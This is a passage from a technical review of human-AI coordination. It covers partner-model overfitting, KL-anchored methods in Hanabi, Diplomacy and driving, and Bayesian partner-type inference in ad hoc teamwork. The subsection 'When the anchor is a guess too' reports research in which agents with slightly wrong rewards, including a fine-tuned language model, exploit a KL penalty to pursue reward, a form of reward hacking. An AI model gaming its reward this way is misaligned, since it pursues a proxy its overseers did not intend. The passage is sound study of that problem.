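The bound assumes a small error after every history, but behaviour cloning keeps only the average error over the recordings small. If one recorded step in a thousand shows a cook waiting at a blocked passage, a clone can be completely wrong about blocked passages while its average error rises by only 0.001. If an agent then blocks the passage for half the game, the clone's predictions are wrong in half of the steps.

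Reinforcement learning leads the agent to try unusual moves, which makes it more likely to reach situations that no recording covers. The clone's replies in those situations are close to arbitrary. If a reply happens to be useful, the agent gets more reward and repeats the move. After enough training, it may rely on reactions that no person would show. This is overfitting to the partner model, and the agent's score with that model rises while it happens.

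A second version of the simulation lemma, in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), separates the two sources of error. One term measures the model's error on the data, and the other how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. More recordings of ordinary play reduce the first term but barely change the second. The survey mentions that some developers let their agents practise in a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time, so that errors have little time to build up. Such runs are too short for an agent to learn to make soup, which has to cook for 20 steps.

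Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, found signs of overfitting in Hanabi. They trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from a website. The clone averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself, while a plain best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with it. The higher score alone is weak evidence of overfitting, because a good player can raise a weak partner's score without exploiting its flaws. But the best response averaged only 21.21 with human experts, who should be better partners than the clone. Dizdarević and colleagues' training schedule for Hanabi also ends with practice with fixed clones, so it could lead to the same overfitting.

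### Staying near human play

If the model is reliable only near recorded play, the agent can be made to stay there. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, do this with an anchor policy, a clone from which the agent departs only at a price. Their method, piKL, looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/anchor(a)]

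Here Q(a) is the estimated future reward of action a. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals the anchor and grows as π favours actions that the anchor considers unlikely. The number λ sets the price. When the other players' behaviour is held fixed, the solution is

P(a) ∝ anchor(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and that the agent values A at 10 and B at 10.5. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.165 for B, so the agent still plays A with probability 0.85. With λ = 0.1, B's weight rises to 0.1 × e^5 ≈ 14.8, and the probability of A falls to 0.06. A plain best response would never play A. B's half-point advantage might be real, or it might come from an error in the partner model, and a large λ keeps the agent from acting on such a small difference. The agent would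 still act on a large advantage: if it valued B at 15, it would play A with probability 0.06 even at λ = 1.

An anchored search can also predict people better than the clone it starts from. Clones of strong players tend to be weaker than the players themselves because they don't look ahead as the players do. Jacob and colleagues tested a chess clone trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, which plays clearly below that level in all but the fastest games. The clone alone predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding a search that weighed the clone's suggestions against their consequences raised this to 54.3%. In Go, the same change raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the clones.

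In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players both help and fight one another, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted people's moves about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against copies of it. With λ = 0.001, piKL scored higher and predicted people's moves better than a search without an anchor. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people.

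### Three steps in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues built a Hanabi agent, piKL3, that uses an anchor at three points. They first improved the partner model. In simulated games, both players searched before each move. The program sampled hands the player might be holding, tried each legal action, and played out the rest of the game thousands of times with the current model. It then weighed the average results against the clone's probabilities, as in the formula above. Each player's λ was around 1, 2, 5 or 10, so that play ranged from average to very strong. Producing 250,000 such games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. The researchers then trained a new model to imitate the games. Playing with a copy of itself, the new model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points, depending on the λ it was set to imitate, compared with the clone's 19.72.

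In the second step, they trained a best response to this stronger model by reinforcement learning, with a light anchor. The agent chooses the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ log anchor(a)

where the anchor is the original clone and λ is 0.1. An action that people take 1% of the time must promise about 0.39 points more than one they take 50% of the time. The anchor therefore decides between actions of nearly equal value and rarely matters otherwise.

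In the third step, the agent searches again before each of its moves in the real game. The anchor is now the trained response, with λ = 2. A person's moves may lead to a position that never came up in training, where the network's choice can be arbitrarily bad. Simulating a few turns is often enough to expose a disastrous move. When the values are close, the high λ makes the agent keep the network's choice.

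Hu and colleagues then recruited 56 testers of different skill levels. Each played one game with a human expert, one with the plain best response and one with piKL3, in random order and without knowing who the partner was. The experts had more than 500 hours of play behind them. A team that lost all three lives scored zero. The average scores were:

| Testers | With human experts | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
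|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The difference between the two programs is not significant, as Hu and colleagues say. It amounts to 25 points over 56 games, and the two newcomers' games account for 20 of those points. With beginners and intermediate players, the plain best response scored slightly higher.

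Both programs scored higher than the human experts did with the same testers, but this result is uncertain. piKL3 led the experts by 2.64 points, and the standard errors of the two averages are 1.28 and 1.47. If we treat the averages as independent, the lead is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, which is not statistically significant. A paired comparison might be more sensitive, since the same people played with all three partners, but Hu and colleagues do not report one. The experts did best with one another. Hu and colleagues think experts know a few common sets of conventions and quickly recognise which one a partner is using.

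In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two programs and knowing which was which. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 over 113 games and 21.21 with the plain best response over 111 (p = 0.097). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 31.86% of games with piKL3 and in 22.52% with the plain best response (p = 0.058). Neither difference is significant at the 5% level. The p-values match the reported averages and standard errors only if the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. The results are in the direction Hu and colleagues had predicted, with the clearest gains among strong players, but more games could still overturn them. The researchers lacked the budget to test the three steps separately, so they also don't know which of them helped.

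Having some human data seems to matter more in Hanabi than in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues note that agents trained without it score around 16 points with a similar clone, while the two programs here reach about 23 with their own partner models. Part of that gap is unsurprising, because only these two programs had practised with such a partner.

### Diplodocus and its human opponents

In no-press Diplomacy, the version without talking, seven players command units on a map of Europe, and each tries to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's move, and players can make almost no progress without such help, though only one can win. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of these squares for all players. The average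 score is one seventh, or 14.3%.

In a seven-player game, a wrong model harms an agent differently than it would in a shared task, because the agent may rely on help that never comes or on blunders that its rivals don't make. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent could protect itself by playing an equilibrium strategy, but this doesn't give the same protection with seven players.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus by anchored self-play. On every turn, Diplodocus computes policies for all seven players that balance a high score against a penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate people. The strength of the penalty is set by λ, and Diplodocus repeatedly draws a new λ for each player during this calculation. A player with a high λ acts much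 like the imitation model, while one with a low λ gives more weight to score. Diplodocus then chooses its own move with a low λ, so it plays mainly for score against a mixture of more and less human-like players. It uses a higher λ in the opening, which makes its first moves more like those of people.

For comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot, an approximate best response to the clone. In training, one player was not anchored to the clone and the other six played almost exactly like it. Bakhtin and colleagues also retrained DORA, an earlier self-play agent that uses no human data. In games against a mixed population of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%, each with a standard error of about 1 point.

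One self-play agent began with networks trained on human games, but nothing in its later training kept it close to human play. It drifted away as training went on and scored only 15% in the same population.

The tournament with people had 200 games and 62 participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Each of the four programs played 50 games. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%. By Elo rating, which corrects for the strength of the opposition, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, BRBot sixth and DORA thirty-second.

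Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results with people don't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, since each score had a standard error of 4 points, and that the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early. The evidence that an anchor improves on a plain best response comes mainly from the games between programs, where the gap was about ten times the standard error of a single score. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

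Bakhtin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The clone makes very bad moves that people rarely make, and a best response learns to wait for them. The clone's blunders also distort the agent's judgement of positions. In a stalemate line, for example, a group of players can hold off a stronger one indefinitely if they place their units precisely. An agent that expects its opponents to make mistakes will overestimate its chances of breaking through.

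### Human anchors for self-driving cars

An anchor can also make self-play compatible with people when there is no partner model to respond to. In two studies of driving, every car in training follows the policy being learned, and human data influences training only through the anchor. Without the anchor, a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

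Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained a clone on 30 minutes of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic recordings. They then trained agents by self-play with a small KL penalty for diverging from the clone. In each of 10,000 new scenes, they replaced a random car with one of these agents while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. Agents trained with the penalty collided less often than those trained by plain self-play (14.65% of cases against 27.30%) and reached their destinations more often, but they also left the road more often (9.25% against 7.00%).

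The penalty in this study measures divergence in the opposite direction from piKL's. It sums anchor(a) log[anchor(a)/π(a)] over actions. This sum becomes very large when the agent almost never does something that people often do. In the example with actions A and B, an agent that always plays B has a divergence of 2.3 by piKL's measure and an infinite one by this study's. Jacob and colleagues found that the direction made little difference in their games.

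Two years later, a much faster simulator made it possible to train for longer. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained agents on 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The researchers varied the amount of human driving behind the anchor and compared the agents with SMART, an imitation-learning model trained on the full dataset. They tested on 10,000 new scenes in which all other traffic repeated its recorded movements:

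| Training | All collisions (%) | At-fault collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Reached goal safely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Anchor from 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| Imitation, full dataset | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

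With 30 minutes of human data, the at-fault collision rate was a third of that for plain self-play and less than half of that for imitation. More data made little difference. The anchor drove poorly on its own, reaching the goal safely in only 37% of the scenes. Self-play evidently corrected most of the anchor's faults while keeping some of its habits.

The other columns are less favourable. All the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as plain self-play did. With only 10 minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, and collisions not counted as the agent's fault rose from 0.6% to 2.5%. A collision counts as the agent's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. One likely reason for the increase is that recorded cars do not brake for the agent. If the agent drives more slowly than the person it replaced, the car behind may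 run into it, whereas a human driver would usually avoid the collision.

The anchored agents drove more slowly and gently. They took 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 steps (3.8 seconds) for plain self-play. They also kept greater distances and gave way at junctions. Their at-fault collisions were usually milder. The change in speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of them, compared with 23.3% for plain self-play.

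Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. With recorded traffic, agents with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs, plain self-play in 4.9%, and the imitation model in 2.7%. The anchored agents' advantage over imitation in at-fault collisions had nearly disappeared, though they still reached their goals far more often. They also tried simple rule-based cars that follow their lane and keep a safe gap to the car ahead. With these, the same anchored agents caused collisions in 2.2% to 3.6% of runs and plain self-play in 3.8%, a smaller difference than with recorded traffic. Real drivers both react and have habits, and neither kind of traffic behaves like them, so these tests can't show how the agents would do on a road.

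The variety of roads in training mattered more than the anchor. In the same 200 scenes, agents with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 34.6% of runs when they had trained on ten scenes, and in 2.6% when they had trained on 50,000.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents directly against the recorded traffic, so the agents learned a best response to fixed recordings. These agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases with recorded traffic, fewer than any agent in the table. But the rate was 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove with copies of themselves, because they had fitted their driving to cars that never react. The researchers suggest that future agents might occasionally practise with the human clone as well as with copies of themselves, which would combine the anchor with a partner model, but they haven't tried it.

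### When the anchor is a guess too

An anchor learned from recordings has the same weakness as a partner model, since it is also only a guess in situations that the recordings don't cover. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied what this means for KL penalties when an agent's reward is slightly wrong. Their work covers language models, which developers commonly fine-tune with such a penalty. The argument also applies to an agent whose estimated values are wrong because of its partner model, since in both cases the agent pursues a high reward or value that it shouldn't trust.

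Suppose people never take a certain action, but the anchor gives it a probability of 1%. The anchor is still an excellent imitation by the usual measure, with a divergence from human behaviour of only 0.01. An agent that copies the anchor incurs no penalty and takes the action 1% of the time. If the action is available at each of 400 steps, the agent will almost certainly take it at least once. With λ = 1, an agent that overestimates the action's value by 5 points will take it 60% of the time. An agent's divergence from people can therefore be infinite even when the agent is close to the anchor and the anchor is close to people.

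Cohen and colleagues prove that more data doesn't remove the problem for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with short programs. For any explanation that fits the recordings, there is another that fits equally well but predicts reward-seeking actions after some kind of event that the recordings don't contain. This second explanation needs a slightly longer program, so the imitator gives it a lower probability, but only by a factor that depends on the extra length. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy while the penalty stays below a limit set by that extra length. The limit is low if the event and the reward are simple to describe. More human data raises the limit only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

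No real clone is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. The original tended not to rule out simple behaviours, as the theory predicts, and the fine-tuned model exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

A different measure of distance wouldn't help. According to Cohen and colleagues, a limit on total variation would fail even with a perfect copy of human behaviour as the anchor. They propose changing the imitator so that it asks a person for help when uncertain instead of spreading its probability over guesses. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method requires too much computation, and they had no practical approximation to test.

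## How can an agent work out what kind of partner it has met?

A clone trained on many people's games blends their habits, but an agent can learn its particular partner's habits from that partner's moves. It can consider several candidate policies, or types, and use the moves to estimate how likely the partner is to be following each one. Designers write types by hand, learn them from recorded games or generate them automatically.

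The agent starts with a prior probability for each type. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that the type gave to each action the partner has taken:

Pr(θ|H) ∝ Pr(θ) · π_θ(b₁|H₀) · π_θ(b₂|H₁) · …

Here θ is a type, b₁ and b₂ are the partner's first two actions, and H₀ and H₁ are the histories just before them. Dividing by the total over all types makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose an agent and its partner are robots that keep meeting in a corridor. They pass if both keep right or both keep left, and otherwise they block each other. The partner is either type A, which keeps right with probability 0.9, or type B, which keeps right with probability 0.4, and the agent initially considers the two types equally likely. Every move to the right multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and every move to the left divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. After three moves right,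 the probability of A is 0.92. A move left then reduces it to 0.65, because it changes the odds more than two moves right do. The agent now expects the partner to keep right with probability 0.73, so it keeps right too, as it should whenever the probability of A is above 0.2.

### Planning with several types in mind

In most tasks, an action also affects what happens later, including what the partner does. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's method for this case, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), comes from *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015). HBA chooses the action a with the highest expected value E, where

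E(a|H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ|H) Σ_b π_θ(b|H) Q(a,b|H)

Q(a,b|H) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a,b) [R(s,a,b) + γ max_a′ E(a′|H′)]

The first line averages over the types and over what each type might do. The second line adds the immediate reward to the value of continuing from the new history H′, which is H extended by both actions and the next state. Since E(a′|H′) uses the belief the agent would hold after H′, an action can be valuable for what it would reveal.

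The calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps considered. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions per step, so looking ten steps ahead in a kitchen without chance events means evaluating about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ sequences. Practical versions look only a few steps ahead or simulate a sample of possible futures.

### When it pays to test the partner

Learning a partner's type can cost reward now. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point per round by cooking alone. If it instead waits at the counter for one round and earns nothing, a helpful partner will start passing it onions, and the team will earn 2 points in every later round. An unhelpful partner ignores it, and the agent goes back to cooking alone. With n rounds left and a probability p that the partner is helpful, cooking alone earns n points and testing the partner earns (n − 1)(1 + p) on average. The test is worth its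 cost when

p > 1/(n − 1)

With eleven rounds left, a 10% chance of a helpful partner is the break-even point. With three rounds left, it is 50%.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) explain in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that HBA makes this comparison without a separate rule for exploration. But it has to plan far enough ahead. At p = 0.2, an agent that plans fewer than seven rounds ahead sees no gain from testing, so it never tests. Albrecht and colleagues therefore suggest that deliberate exploration may still be worthwhile when the planning horizon is short or when the agent is learning new types during play.

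A wrong prior can have the same effect. If the agent puts p at 0.05 with eleven rounds left, it cooks alone and scores 11 points, even if the partner is helpful and testing would have led to 20. Nothing it observes will correct the prior, because helpful and unhelpful partners behave identically as long as the agent never waits at the counter.

This example shows a limit of the main theorem of Albrecht and colleagues, which extends a 1993 result by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. If the partner keeps one type throughout, the agent's set contains this type, and the prior gives every type in the set a positive probability, then the agent's predictions of future play become as accurate as one likes. But these predictions cover only what will happen given how the agent itself plays. The agent in the kitchen predicts its partner perfectly from the first round and still gives up nine points.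 In experiments, Albrecht and colleagues found that the prior can significantly affect long-term reward, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

Some tests also do lasting damage. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner who cooperates as long as the agent does, but who may respond to a single defection by defecting forever. The agent doesn't know whether the probability of this is 0.1 or 0.5, and considers the two equally likely. If it defects once to find out and the partner turns hostile, it loses a cooperative partner, and its belief in the higher figure rises to 0.83. Its belief then stays there, because the partner would now always defect in either case.

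### When none of the types is right

Suppose the robot in the corridor strictly alternates, starting with right. Each pair of moves multiplies the odds of A by 2.25/6 = 0.375, so the agent becomes ever more certain of B. From the seventh meeting on, the agent always keeps left. It expects to succeed 60% of the time but succeeds only half the time. An agent that alternated in step with the robot would always succeed.

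More data only makes the agent more confident in the wrong type. When the true policy is missing from the set, Bayesian belief generally settles on the type whose predictions are closest on average, measured by KL divergence. Here the agent settles on type B because 0.4 is close to the actual share of moves to the right. Neither type can represent the order of the moves, which the agent needs.

Bayes' rule compares types only with one another, so to notice that all of them are wrong, the agent has to check how well the most probable one fits the data. If B were the true type, a run of twenty strictly alternating moves would have a probability of about one in 800,000. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic test of this kind, which combines several statistics and learns their expected distribution during the interaction. In their experiments, the test was accurate and needed little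 computation.

A wrong set of types isn't always harmful. If the partner in the corridor keeps right 80% of the time, an agent that settles on type A still responds correctly. Albrecht and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with an end state. Roughly, even if its types differ from the partner's true policy, HBA still completes the task optimally if the process it expects and the real one match step by step in their probabilities. This relation is called probabilistic bisimulation.

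Partners who switch between types cause a different failure. If one type always plays A and another always plays B, a partner who plays both actions rules out both types, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them. This handles the switching partner but fails in simpler cases. If a partner always plays A, the sum rule gives a probability of 2/3 to the type that always plays A and 1/3 to a type that tosses a coin, however long the game lasts. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum rule finds the right proportions if the types hardly ever choose the same action and hardly ever randomise. It wouldn't help in the corridor, because both types' totals rise by exactly 1 over each pair of alternating moves. The agent therefore never favours B, so it always keeps right and still succeeds only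 half the time.

A type also describes behaviour in one task, and the partner may behave differently in the next. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, instead infer what the partner is able to do. Their agent represents abilities as a list of yes-or-no values, plans how the team would act under various lists, and keeps the lists that reproduce the behaviour it saw. It can use the result in any later task with the same partner. The first version of the method compared the partner's behaviour with a single optimal plan, so a capable person who chose another route could look incapable. In 225 Overcooked recordings from 15 people, behaviour often differed from the planner's. Comparing it with a varied set of plans substantially improved the estimates.

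### PLASTIC in the pursuit game and robot soccer

In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) built an agent that knows how its environment works and has played with other teammates, but not with its current ones. PLASTIC–Model, one of two versions of their PLASTIC algorithm, trains a model of each past teammate by supervised learning and uses the models to plan. They tested it in the pursuit game, in which a team must surround a moving prey on a grid. The game has about 10¹³ states, so the planner simulates a sample of possible futures. For each simulation, it draws one teammate type according to its current belief and keeps that type to the end, because drawing a new type at every step could lead to situations that no single type would ever produce.

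Learned models are never exact, and under Bayes' rule a good model that gives one observed action a probability of zero drops out for good. A poor model that guesses evenly survives. PLASTIC therefore uses a more cautious update:

new weight = old weight × [1 − η(1 − P)]

where P is the probability the model gave to the observed action and η is at most 0.5. Even a completely wrong prediction can only halve a model's weight. In the corridor with η = 0.5, three moves right raise type A to 0.71 instead of 0.92, and the move left lowers it to 0.63. Barrett and colleagues expected this rule to beat Bayes' rule when the true model is missing, and their informal tests supported this.

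They also write that the rule converges to the true model if the library contains it. This holds for a partner who acts predictably but can fail for one who randomises. Suppose the partner keeps right 60% of the time, and the library contains this type and another that keeps right 80% of the time. Over ten typical meetings with η = 0.5, the true type's weight is multiplied by 0.8⁶ × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.063 and the false type's by 0.9⁶ × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.069, so the agent slowly becomes convinced of the false type. The best response to both types is the same here, but in general the rule favours overconfident models.

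Caution doesn't make up for a missing type, either. With the alternating robot, the belief still drifts to B, only more slowly.

Robot soccer has continuous positions and actions, which make planning with models difficult. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) introduces PLASTIC–Policy for this case. PLASTIC–Policy uses reinforcement learning to learn a response to each past team. To recognise a new team, it searches the recordings of each past team for the situation most like the present one, and checks whether play then continued as it does with the new team. It then uses the response it learned for the best-matching team.

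Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in the pursuit game and seven in soccer. Independent developers wrote the teammates, and nobody ensured that they were similar. PLASTIC still found similarities to past teammates and adapted quickly. Barrett and colleagues also measured how much the agent knew about its teammates in advance, on a scale where 1 means exact predictions and 0 means guessing uniformly. The agent scored 0.425 in the smaller soccer task, where it knew that its teammate was one of seven, and 0.295 in the full task.

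Neves and Sardinha (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, made the soccer test harder by removing the current teammate from the library. The agent played against two defenders alongside one of five programs from robot soccer competitions, and the library held responses only to the other four. They compared PLASTIC–Policy with an agent that started from the response to the most similar teammate and kept training. PLASTIC–Policy scored in 61%, 55%, 53% and 47% of games with four of the teammates, compared with 62%, 58%, 51% and 52% for the agent that kept training. A response to a similar teammate was therefore nearly as good as one adjusted to the actual teammate. These averages do not reflect how long recognition took, because the researchers allowed 25 games before the agent settled on the most similar teammate.

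### Replacing the list of types with a network

A library needs a separate response for every type. *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020) instead describes the partner by a set of numbers θ, such as the strengths of its preferences. One of the paper's agents stores responses for a sample of values of θ and uses the response for the value nearest to its current estimate. The other uses a single network that takes both the estimate and the state as input, so it can apply what it learned with one partner to similar partners.

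They prove a limit on what an agent can lose by responding to a slightly wrong θ. If the estimate is off by ε, the loss is at most

εα r_max/(1 − γ) + I√(2βε) r_max/(1 − γ)²

Here α and β measure how quickly the rewards and the partner's behaviour change with θ, r_max is the highest reward per step, and I measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the partner's actions can change the next state. With α = 0, β = 1, γ = 0.9, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.4 points out of a possible 10 if I is 0.1. If I is 1, the bound is 14 points, more than the agent could earn. The second term contains a square root, so halving it requires an estimate four times as accurate.

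A designer still has to decide what the numbers in θ stand for. Mirsky and colleagues describe later methods in which a network called the encoder learns to compress the partner's recent behaviour into a vector, or embedding, that serves as the partner's type. The policy receives this vector along with the current situation. In one such method, LIAM (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021), the encoder uses only what the agent sees and does. A second network, used only during training, has to reconstruct the partner's observations and actions from the vector, so the vector must contain information about the partner. An embedding can represent partners that fall between those seen in training, but the encoder may not produce a sensible vector for a partner unlike any of them.

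A network with memory can in principle learn to recognise partners from reward alone, as Yu and colleagues' cooking agent did. In-context reinforcement learning extends this idea by giving a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, a long record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards. The transformer is supposed to improve during play without any change to its weights.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested whether this works with unfamiliar cooks who can see only part of the kitchen. They trained agents by reinforcement learning with 80 different teammates, recorded how the agents improved, and kept about 150 million steps of these records. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to predict the learning agent's next action, in the hope that it will imitate the process of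 learning. Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) trains one to predict the best action from a sample of experience. A third method, AMAGO-Offline, uses the same records but trains for reward. The test teammates were scripted programs of four kinds, and the learners played 100 games with each teammate. The average scores were:

| Test | Algorithm Distillation | DPT | AMAGO-Offline | Random actions |
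|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

These averages partly reflect the choice of teammates. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable scripted cooks scored 40 with either transformer and between 35 and 40 with a partner who acted at random, so they needed hardly any help. With the least capable cooks, almost no pair scored. Most of the remaining difference comes from two kitchens. In one, Algorithm Distillation and DPT averaged 5.5 and 9.1 points, against 0.2 for random actions. In the other, the two transformers averaged −7.9 and −15.9, against 0 for random actions, because the game subtracts points for wrong deliveries.

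The better evidence against adaptation is that scores stayed flat over the 100 games. Jing and colleagues lengthened the record from 250 to 2,000 steps, enlarged the networks and added the teammate's actions to the input, but none of these changes clearly improved scores during play. Tests with unfamiliar trained teammates also showed a failure to adapt, so the gap between trained and scripted teammates was not the only cause. The main comparison doesn't include an agent trained specifically for each test teammate, so it is unclear how much a perfect learner could have gained.

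### Choosing between specialists

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, suggest that a single network may fail to adapt because a compromise that works passably with everyone is easier to learn than recognising each partner and switching strategy. Training can get stuck on that compromise. Their example is a signalling game of 16 rounds. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number or passes. A correct guess earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. There are 24 ways to assign the signals to the numbers, and Bob can work out Alice's because he learns the number after each round. A Bob trained with a few Alices did about as well as their own method, but he fell behind as more Alices were added to training.

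Their method, TBS, trains several specialists and selects one during play. It first groups the training partners by how well they play together. If J(A,B) is the average score when a player from pair A joins one from pair B, the similarity of the pairs is

s(A,B) = [J(A,B) + J(B,A)]/[J(A,A) + J(B,B)]

Two pairs that score 200 on their own and 150 when mixed have a similarity of 0.75. A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by similarity, and TBS trains one best response for each group. In one kitchen, the algorithm sorted ten pairs into three groups.

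To select a specialist, TBS uses a simple form of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. For each group, a network predicts which of 44 high-level actions the partner intends, such as picking up an onion. A general network, trained on all the groups, makes the same prediction. The agent starts with a random specialist, then switches to the one for the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's, measured by KL divergence summed over the game. TBS treats the general network's predictions as the partner's real intentions, so the selection is less reliable if those predictions are wrong for an unusual partner.

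The researchers tested TBS in seven Overcooked kitchens with ten partners not used in training. It matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the room. When the researchers increased the training pool in Counter Circuit from 5 to 75 partners, both methods improved, but TBS improved more. A rival method that selects specialists by a Bayesian update chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often than TBS did, but TBS had the higher average score. All the partners were trained the same way, with randomly altered rewards, so the results provide little evidence about how TBS would perform with people.

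### Teams that grow and shrink

With more teammates, the agent has more combinations to consider. If every player has six actions, two players have 36 joint actions, five have 7,776 and ten have about 60 million. Likewise, five teammates who could each be any of ten types could form 100,000 different teams. If the teammates' types are independent, HBA can keep a separate belief about each teammate, which requires only 50 probabilities. Their types may be related, though, for example if one laboratory supplied the whole team. PLASTIC–Policy captures such relationships by treating each team as a unit, but it then needs a new response for every new combination of teammates.

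*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) studies teams whose members can come and go during a task. Its method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), infers teammates' types, predicts their actions and estimates the value of joint actions. GPL uses graph neural networks because an ordinary network expects an input of fixed size. A graph neural network treats each agent as a node and applies the same calculation to any number of nodes. When a teammate arrives, the network adds a node and starts to infer the teammate's type, and it removes the node when the teammate leaves.

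GPL keeps the last step manageable by splitting the value into contributions from single agents and from pairs:

Q(s,a) = Σ_i Q_i(s,a_i) + Σ_{i<j} Q_ij(s,a_i,a_j)

If the value of a joint action is a sum of values for single actions and pairs of actions, ten agents with six actions each need 60 single values and 45 × 36 = 1,620 pair values in a given state, instead of about 60 million joint values. The agent combines the single and pair values with its predictions of its teammates' actions to find its own best action. But a sum over pairs can't exactly represent a task that succeeds only if three agents act together, such as lifting a heavy table.

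GPL got significantly more reward than standard reinforcement-learning methods, including when teammates joined and left in a pattern it had not seen in training. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the joint action values, which let the agent learn how its teammates' actions affect its reward and learn useful behaviour from those teammates.

### When teammates act out of sight

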